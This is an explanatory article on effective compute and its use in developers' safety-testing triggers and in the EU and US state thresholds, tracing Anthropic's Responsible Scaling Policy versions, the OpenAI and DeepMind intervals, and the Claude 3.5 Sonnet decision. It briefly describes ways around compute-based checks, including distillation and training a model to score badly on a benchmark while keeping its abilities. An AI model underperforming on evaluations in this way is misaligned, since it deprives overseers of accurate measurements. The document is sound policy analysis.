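# Effective compute as a measure for AI safety thresholds and scaling commitments

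## What effective compute measures

Effective compute is an estimate of the computation used to train an artificial intelligence model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. These methods improve quickly, so a new model can match an older one with far fewer arithmetic operations, and a plain count of operations would rank the new model too low. Effective compute is the number of operations the older method would have needed to reach the new model's performance. Since 2023, some AI developers have used it to decide when to repeat their safety tests, and people disagree about whether laws should also use it in place of the plain count.

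### Operations, training and loss

Computers train AI models by doing arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a decimal point. A single addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total for a whole training run is the model's training compute, also called raw compute to distinguish it from the adjusted figure, effective compute. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the number of operations a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run.

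Outsiders can do the same calculation for models whose developers never published a figure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* did so for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. Assuming the cards ran at a third of their top speed, training took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, twenty million times as many.

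Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that can hold a conversation or write code. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success.

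Developers judge pretraining by the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen before. For every token in a test text, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss over *N* tokens is then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and lower is better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one eighth the loss would be 2.08. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2 and 8, which one can read as the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between. That is why some writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

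Loss falls predictably as training compute grows. Researchers show this by training a series of increasingly large models with the same method and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. For language models, the curve has followed a power law over several orders of magnitude of compute. Developers can use it to forecast the loss of a very large run before training. They can also use it in reverse, to estimate how much compute a given loss would require, and most estimates of effective compute depend on some version of this step.

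The curve relates compute only to loss. According to Heim and Koessler, loss correlates with what a model can do, which correlates with the risk it poses, but neither correlation is tight. Abilities can appear to jump while loss falls gradually.

### Multiplying by efficiency

The definition is short:

effective compute = raw compute × efficiency multiplier

The efficiency multiplier is the number of times more compute an older method, called the reference method, would need to match the new model. Suppose a developer trained its last model with 10^25 operations and its next one with 2 × 10^25, using a method three times as efficient. The old method would have needed 6 × 10^25 operations to match the new model, so raw compute has doubled and effective compute has increased by a factor of 6.

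A developer that had promised new safety tests at every fourfold rise in compute, as Anthropic (2023) did in its first safety policy, would have to test this model if it went by effective compute, which rose sixfold. If it went by raw compute, which only doubled, it could wait for the next model.

Raw compute can fall while performance holds steady. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which scores models on a single index built from many benchmarks, compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If Grok 4's method is the reference, GPT-5 has a multiplier of about 5, so the two models have about the same effective compute.

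An effective compute figure is meaningful only relative to a reference method. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports that its training recipe is more than 10 times as efficient as those used for the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also reports matching one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about one-fiftieth as many operations. Both claims can be true because they compare the recipe with different references.

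A multiplier also needs a test that defines "match". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published losses come from a fixed set of its own program code that it held back from training. Another company would have a different held-back set and would probably split text into tokens differently, which also changes the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) names two obvious problems with comparing losses across developers: they split text into tokens differently, and loss covers only pretraining.

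That omission is large. Even in 2024, when fine-tuning a finished model typically took about 1% of the compute used to pretrain it, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training methods could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Loss measures none of this improvement. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all. So a developer that improved only its post-training would report no rise in effective compute on a loss test, but possibly a steep rise on a test of programming skill.

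Effective compute therefore has no absolute value. A statement such as "this model has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25" is incomplete without the reference method whose operations are being counted and the test used to establish equivalence. Heim and Koessler's example of a complete statement is "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Economists must choose a base year and a basket of goods to correct for inflation, and these correspond to the reference method and the test.

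### The 2020 calculation

The OpenAI post summarised *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a paper by two of the company's researchers (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). To separate progress in methods from growth in spending, they held performance constant and measured the fall in compute needed to reach it. They took public versions of well-known image-recognition networks and trained each from scratch until it matched AlexNet, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Improvements in chips at the historical rate known as Moore's law would have yielded a factor of 11 over the same years.

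Their paper also collected comparisons from translation and games:

| Older system | Newer system | Task | Compute saving at equal performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EfficientNet | Image recognition | 44× | 16 months |
| ResNet | EfficientNet | Image recognition | 10× | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61× | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | Translation | 9× | 4 months |
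| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2 (video game) | 5× | 25 days |

On the same translation task, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute than a system three years older and 9 times less than one a year older. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing the Go and Dota figures with the others, since each came from a single group over a short period.

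Small training choices also changed the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images and gained almost nothing in the remaining 28. If its training had stopped at 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A minor change to the newer networks' training schedule often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 while leaving their final accuracy about the same. These differences arose even though the researchers had public code and could rerun everything themselves.

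"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This is the product of two figures: a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used in the largest training runs, taken from an earlier OpenAI analysis, and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The paper's 44-fold efficiency gain is not used here because the network that achieved it came out in 2019. To explain the estimate, Hernandez and Brown describe scaling up a 2012 model until it reached 2018 abilities, with more operations, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the question because nobody could observe the answer.

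Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. It combines a factor of 300,000 from game-playing systems and other very large training runs with a factor of 25 from small image classifiers. They thought 25 was probably too low, because translation had improved faster and their method doesn't count the research that first makes an ability possible. They thought that research might be worth a factor of 100 or more.

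Later estimates of the efficiency gain still vary. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that the compute required for a higher score on the same ImageNet test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over a decade, that compounds to a saving of about 10,000-fold, compared with about 180-fold for Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month halving time.

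For AI in general, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Effective compute is still useful to forecasters because it puts spending and research on one scale. If raw compute grows 4-fold a year, the long-run rate Heim and Koessler report for the years since 2010, then effective compute grows between 12-fold and 240-fold a year, depending on the efficiency estimate. A range that wide is a nuisance in a forecast, but it is a more serious problem when obligations depend on the number. They have since 2023, when developers began writing effective compute into their safety policies.

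### A company's trigger and a line in law

A trigger is a measured value at which a duty begins. When a developer sets a trigger for its own safety tests, it compares its newest model with the last one it tested, and only the ratio of their effective compute matters. The developer can choose any reference method and any test, as long as it keeps using them. It also has all the data. If its estimate is off by a factor of two, the safety tests happen somewhat early or late.

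A legal threshold has to apply one number to the models of many companies, so a regulator using effective compute would first have to fix a reference method and a test for everyone. Developers would then have to supply figures that rest on their trade secrets, and the regulator would need to be able to defend the result if a company disputed it. Developers can calculate raw compute before a run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, but the efficiency multiplier depends on how the trained model performs. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26, which the government has since revoked, were both raw counts. Effective compute could work well inside a company but poorly in a statute, so evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the other.

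There are three main positions on what to measure. Supporters of effective compute hold that a trigger should respond to better methods as well as to more operations, because either can make a model more dangerous. Others would count raw operations, which are easy to measure and hard to fake, and use the count only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler recommend this role for compute thresholds, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts it if lawmakers use such thresholds at all. A third group would measure the model itself instead of its inputs, either by testing it for dangerous abilities or, as Pachocki proposes, by having developers agree on limits for its loss.

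## The case for effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Developers want to test a model for dangerous abilities before it acquires them, but nobody can predict how much scaling will produce one. In September 2023, Anthropic judged that its best model, Claude 2, posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It did not know how much more scaling would change that, and it saw a real chance that the next generation would be enough. A company in that position has to keep testing as it scales, and it needs some quantity to decide how far apart to space the tests.

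Raw compute leaves out a large part of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the training compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and that better methods added a further factor of 2.8 a year. A company that grew at those rates and tested at every fourfold rise in raw compute would test about once a year. Its effective compute, which also counts better methods, would grow 11.8-fold a year and rise fourfold in less than seven months. The gap is widest for a company that improves its methods at the same rate but buys no more chips. Its effective compute quadruples in about sixteen months, but a trigger based on raw compute never requires a test.

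Testing models on a fixed schedule would avoid the problem of measuring effective compute, but the schedule would not adjust to the pace of development. A company may train nothing new for six months and then produce a model ten times larger in two months.

Developers also already have most of the data they need to estimate effective compute. Training software reports the loss throughout a run, so staff can compare the new model with the last one from day to day. Tests for dangerous abilities are slower and more expensive, and researchers usually have to fine-tune the model before running them. A company can use effective compute to decide when to run these tests, even in the middle of a training run, while there is still time to stop it.

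### The 2023 policy, step by step

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Each level required certain security measures before the company trained such a model, and further precautions before it released one. Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to scale outpaced its safety work, and it counted better algorithms as scaling, just as it did more compute.

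The company therefore had to notice that a model was approaching level 3 before it got there. Its definition of effective compute left out improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning techniques. In practice, the company would track how the model's abilities scaled, for example by the loss on a test set, but loss does not reflect gains from fine-tuning.

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools that models use, which the compute trigger could miss. A partly trained model has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so staff would fine-tune it before testing it. The company thought higher safety levels might require testing at every twofold rise.

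If a test came back positive and the security measures for the next level were ready, staff would activate them and continue training. Otherwise they would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming. If not, they could not resume until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. And if the model had already passed into the next level, the company would lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

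### Why a fourfold interval fits inside a sixfold buffer

A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to come out positive somewhat early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, with the warning appearing at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous.

Suppose the warning level is 10^26 operations of effective compute, the danger level is 6 × 10^26, and tests are run at every fourfold increase. The worst case is a test that falls just short of the warning level. A test at 0.99 × 10^26 finds nothing, and the next one, at 3.96 × 10^26, comes out positive when the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. With an eightfold interval, the next test would come at 7.92 × 10^26, when the model was already dangerous. In general, with an interval *r* and a buffer *b*, the worst case leaves a factor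 of *b*/*r* between the first positive test and the danger level, so the scheme guarantees a warning in time only if *r* is smaller than *b*. If the warning level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the first positive result in the fourfold example comes on average at about twice the warning level, which leaves a factor of three.

The remaining factor of 1.5 was meant to let Anthropic keep training while it ran the tests. If a run takes sixty days to reach 3.96 × 10^26, it needs about thirty-one more at constant speed to reach the danger level. Later versions of the policy set a goal of finishing the tests and the decision within about a month, which would just fit. Because the buffer is a ratio of compute, it gives less time on faster hardware. A larger cluster that reached the same point in twenty days would leave the company only ten days.

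The scheme's weakest point was its assumption that the buffer really is sixfold. A developer can measure the interval between tests during training. To establish the buffer, it has to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do, which is close to the question the tests exist to answer. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it reported that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. If an ability arrived abruptly, a model could reach the danger level at only twice the effective compute of the warning level, and a developer testing at fourfold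 intervals could miss it until the next test.

### Other companies' intervals

OpenAI chose a shorter interval. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) committed the company to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" occurred. The framework did not define effective compute or name a reference method. The breakthrough clause is redundant in principle, since effective compute already counts better algorithms. It makes sense only if OpenAI expected some breakthroughs to improve a model in ways that its measure would not capture.

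One of the framework's criteria for "critical" model autonomy, the highest level, is that a model can carry out AI research on its own, such as finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency. With a single discovery of that kind, the model could bring its successor to the edge of the next round of tests without any extra chips. The framework also describes a fictional scenario in which OpenAI staff discover a much better way of prompting. Their updated forecast has cyberattack ability reaching "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. A trigger based on training loss would not be set off by this discovery, because a better prompt doesn't change the training. In the scenario, OpenAI conducts a fast-track review, then halts the new model's development until safeguards are in place.

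In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

The table below compares the three intervals with Anthropic's sixfold buffer. The other two companies did not adopt that buffer, so the comparison shows only what each interval would require. The last column uses Anthropic's estimate of overall growth, 35-fold a year, which is the product of the two rates above and a factor of 3 for post-training.

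| Company and date | Interval | Latest point at which a warning first shows | Room left before danger, with a sixfold buffer | Time between tests at 35-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | 2× the warning level | 3× | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 4× the warning level | 1.5× | 4.7 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 6× the warning level | none | 6 months |

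Testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute requires a buffer well above sixfold, so the tests must trigger while the model is still far from dangerous. Such tests are harder to design and produce more false alarms. Testing at every twofold increase leaves much more room for error if the buffer turns out smaller than planned, but it requires a full round of testing about every ten weeks.

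In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". It was releasing better models more often, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. It tied tests of the most serious abilities to each deployment that the framework covers. It also changed its yardstick for self-improving AI to one based on time instead of compute. One sign of the critical level is now that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

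### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet decision

Only one decision under these rules is public in any detail. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it had to decide whether the model needed the full protocol, which it had already applied to Claude 3 Opus, its most capable model until then. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the new model improved on Opus but did not reach the fourfold threshold.

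This was surprising because the same document reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems on an internal programming test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus and 21% for Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model of the previous family. The problems came from real changes to open-source software. The model had to navigate an unfamiliar codebase, typically edit three or four files, and pass tests it could not see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Opus was 26 percentage points, wider than Opus's 17-point lead over Claude 3 Sonnet.

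Critics took this as evidence that a fourfold interval was too coarse. The skill mattered for safety because one of the dangers on Anthropic's list was a model that could act on its own, and the company's safety tests for autonomy resembled this programming test. If the score on such a test can nearly double without triggering mandatory safety tests, the threshold seems to be in the wrong place. Anthropic did not publish the ratio it had measured or the test behind it, so outsiders could not tell whether the new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of Opus or 3.9 times.

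A percentage score can climb quickly when many problems are of similar difficulty, because a modest gain in skill lets the model solve many more of them. A rise from 38% to 64% therefore need not mean that the model is nearly twice as able. Some of the gain may also have come from post-training, which Anthropic covered with its three-month testing interval instead of the compute trigger. A stronger argument for the rule is that it worked on its own terms. If the tests on Opus found no warning signs and the buffer was really sixfold, then the danger level was at least six times Opus's effective compute, and a model with less than four times Opus's effective compute had to be below it.

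But those terms include the buffer, and Anthropic conceded four months later that it had not established the buffer in every area. I think the sounder form of the objection is that a fourfold interval is defensible if the buffer holds, but nobody could show that it did.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though the rule in its policy did not require it, because it considered regular testing before a release worthwhile. Staff measured what the model knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. They also gave it hacking challenges and programming problems. For each area, they set a score in advance at which they would consult a council of internal and outside experts. The model did better than Opus in the risky areas but stayed below all of these scores, and Anthropic kept it at level 2. The UK's AI Safety Institute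 tested a near-final version before release, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did an initial study of its autonomy. These results suggest that the rule did no harm in this case, but they are little evidence about the next one, because the company was free to skip the tests.

The policy already contained part of a remedy, because it required Anthropic to forecast each new model's abilities for its executives and board before training. If Anthropic had also published these forecasts and promised to shorten the interval between tests whenever a model beat them by some margin, a jump like this one would have counted as evidence about the trigger itself.

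A trigger based on compute used can also miss a large gain in ability when a company trains a small model on far more text than is efficient, which companies do because small models are cheaper to run. For example, a model might take 120 units of compute to train. A second model, a third of the size but trained on nine times as much text, takes 360 units and performs about the same. A third, three times the size of the original and trained on three times as much text as the original, takes 1,080 units and is much better. Each step triples the compute used, which is too small a rise to trigger a test, yet the whole gain in ability, equivalent to a ninefold rise in efficiently used compute, comes in the second step.

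Whether this gap exists depends on how effective compute is defined and which model the count starts from. If the developer works out effective compute from performance, as Anthropic's example of loss on a test set implies, the first step counts as no increase and the second as a ninefold increase, which triggers a test. Measuring from the last tested model also closes the gap, unless the company tested the middle one. The gap remains only if a company multiplies the compute it used by a fixed efficiency factor and restarts the count at the middle model.

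### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: risk-relevant domains

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, kept the factor of four but changed what it measured. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests "in risk-relevant domains" or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model that did not meet this standard needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order an assessment at any time.

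Anthropic explained in the change log that the three-month interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones. In its review, it admitted finishing the latest round three days late because it had used the time to improve the tests. It said it removed the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. Without a stated buffer, the fourfold interval determines how often the company tests, but not how far a model can overshoot between tests. In place of the buffer, staff had to estimate informally how much the results would improve before the next round through further training and better techniques.

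A footnote in the May 2025 version, 2.2, kept the usual definition of effective compute but tied it to performance on relevant tasks. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining on a weighted mix of data sets, such as programming and science. The company called the method an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric. The metric still excluded gains from fine-tuning, which the company measured in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate them.

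Under these rules, the six-month limit would probably trigger most tests. At the average growth rates that Anthropic cited for pretraining alone, effective compute takes nearly seven months to rise fourfold. The fourfold rule would matter mainly for a sudden large jump.

Version 2.2 also gave effective compute two smaller roles. If a model fell just below a danger threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise in effective compute. If a model needed level-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability, which it defined as "1x or more" of the first model's effective compute.

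### Effective scaling as a danger threshold

The policy's most ambitious use of the concept was to help define which abilities call for stronger safeguards, rather than when to run tests. Since version 2.0, these abilities had included the power to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The worry was that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep pace. A March 2025 revision made this a separate threshold from the ability to replace an entry-level researcher.

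In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic quantified the threshold. The company multiplied yearly growth of 4.2-fold from compute, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from post-training to get about 35-fold a year. A model would meet the threshold if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose, or was on course to rise, by two years' worth in a single year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

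Squaring the annual rate makes the threshold sensitive to its weakest input, the factor of 3 for post-training, which Anthropic described as an informal estimate. With a factor of 2, the annual rate is about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold. With a factor of 4, they are 47-fold and 2,200-fold. A disagreement over whether the factor is 2 or 4 therefore changes the threshold by a factor of four, but it would largely cancel out in a ratio between two of the company's own models.

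### Version 3: judgement in place of a number

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the old assessments with public Risk Reports every three to six months, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The research threshold became a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, not just the productivity of researchers.

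Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish an analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The company must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy has no fourfold rule and sets no figure for either judgement.

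Effective compute now appears only in one footnote, which uses the term "effective scaleup" to illustrate what doubling the pace means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Two years' progress in one year would then be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The threshold itself now compares the pace with the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The threshold would not apply if AI tools only kept the pace steady while other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

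Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite, both about the policy as a whole. The first is a collective action problem. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but it came to think that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. The second is that it could not say in much detail, ahead of time, which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The change log gives no separate reason for dropping the fourfold trigger, and neither argument fully applies to it. The trigger only determined when to test a model, not whether the model was dangerous, and a company can set that timing in advance even if it does not yet know which tests it will use.

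Post-training may be the better explanation, though Anthropic did not offer it. The 2025 footnote covered effective compute in pretraining only, and that figure becomes less useful for deciding when to test as more of a model's abilities come from later stages.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. That is true, but the change makes revisions harder for people outside the company to see, because they no longer show up as a new number. The change also matters beyond Anthropic, because lawmakers have built on these policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as examples. Anthropic also had reason to be wary of judgement calls. Two weeks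 before the rewrite, it wrote that ruling out its entry-level research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on the programming test, against 38% for Opus. Most people would have called it significantly more capable, so the 2026 rule would probably have required a published analysis, whereas the fourfold rule required nothing. But the decision would have rested on the company's opinion of its own model, with no threshold for anyone else to check it against.

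## The case for counting raw operations

Outsiders will struggle to dispute a company's opinion that a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. They can more easily dispute a count of operations, since it depends on how many chips ran for how long. Heim and Koessler have made the fullest case for basing laws on such a count, though they concede that it is a very crude measure of danger. They argue that when a regulator is deciding which models to examine closely, a number that is easy to calculate before training is more useful than an accurate one available only afterwards.

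A developer can estimate the number of operations before training because it has to plan a large run in detail, and a lot of money depends on the estimate. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call an optimistic assumption, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Because the estimate comes before training, a law can attach duties to the training itself. For example, a developer that expects to exceed the threshold can secure its computers against theft before the run begins. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test.

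Raw operations are easy to count because nobody has to run the model, fine-tune it or agree on a benchmark. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Companies that rent out chips can check a customer's usage without seeing its code or data.

A raw count is also hard for a developer to evade, because with a fixed training method, cutting compute makes the model weaker. If a law set its threshold at a benchmark score instead, a company could train its model to do badly on that benchmark while keeping the abilities the benchmark was supposed to detect. A better training method does let a developer fit more ability under a compute threshold, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair as a judgement of motive, but a regulator could still miss a model it wanted to examine.

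Their rule is that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government and test its model. The safeguards it needs should then depend on the test results, not the count. A regulator may demand some precautions, such as tight security, as soon as the developer crosses the threshold, but should let the developer drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The EU's Digital Services Act already treats websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

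### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, describes two methods. A developer can start from its hardware and multiply four numbers:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its top speed. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) reported 370,000 hours of H100 chip use. These chips peak at 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which gives 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 operations.

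At the same speed and utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. At $1.80 an hour, it would cost $10 million, somewhat more than Heim and Koessler's figure. Utilisation of about 70% would bring the cost down to theirs. Outsiders have to guess the utilisation, but the developer can read it from its logs.

The other method starts from the design of the model. For many language models, the count is roughly

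operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Another of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. That is about a ninth of the total for the billion-parameter model, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The formula holds only for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter.

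### What the count includes

Neither method specifies which computation to count toward a model. The EU's AI Act includes compute used for work meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The European Commission reads this as a general rule to count everything that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges two models into a new one, it has to count the compute used to train both.

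Heim and Koessler favored counting only pretraining compute. They argued that researchers had fitted scaling laws to pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, at most about 14% as much as pretraining in the language models they knew of. They also worried that developers would have to recount after every round of fine-tuning. The argument about size is weaker now because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, and the broader legal definition handles this better.

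The Commission's exclusions matter more for the comparison with effective compute. A developer need not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The last exclusion is sensible, since a company could hardly divide years of research among its models, but it means that a discovery that halves the compute needed for training only lowers the count.

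Developers may also leave out the training of the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a parent and 10^24 to distil a smaller model from it. If the parent's training is left out, the smaller model falls well under the EU's threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model far above that threshold.

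The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, the true count is within 30% of it, and the developer must document its assumptions. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true count could therefore be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. That range is narrow compared with published estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which run from 3-fold to 60-fold. Every operation counts the same, whether the chip uses precise numbers or heavily rounded ones.

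### The EU's threshold

Crossing 10^25 operations creates a legal presumption that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

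A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The count therefore mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the argument. This use of the count is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

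Under the guidelines, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

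### California and New York

The American states set a threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a training run in which it intends to use that many. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

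Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, so developers covered by the state's count of operations must then apply their own tests. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California doesn't approve models before release. Developers can't seek an exemption by arguing that a model is harmless, and officials can't designate a dangerous model that falls below the operations threshold. Because the duties are light, the lack of an exemption matters less than officials' inability to designate models. Lawmakers acknowledged this gap in the bill's findings, noting that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

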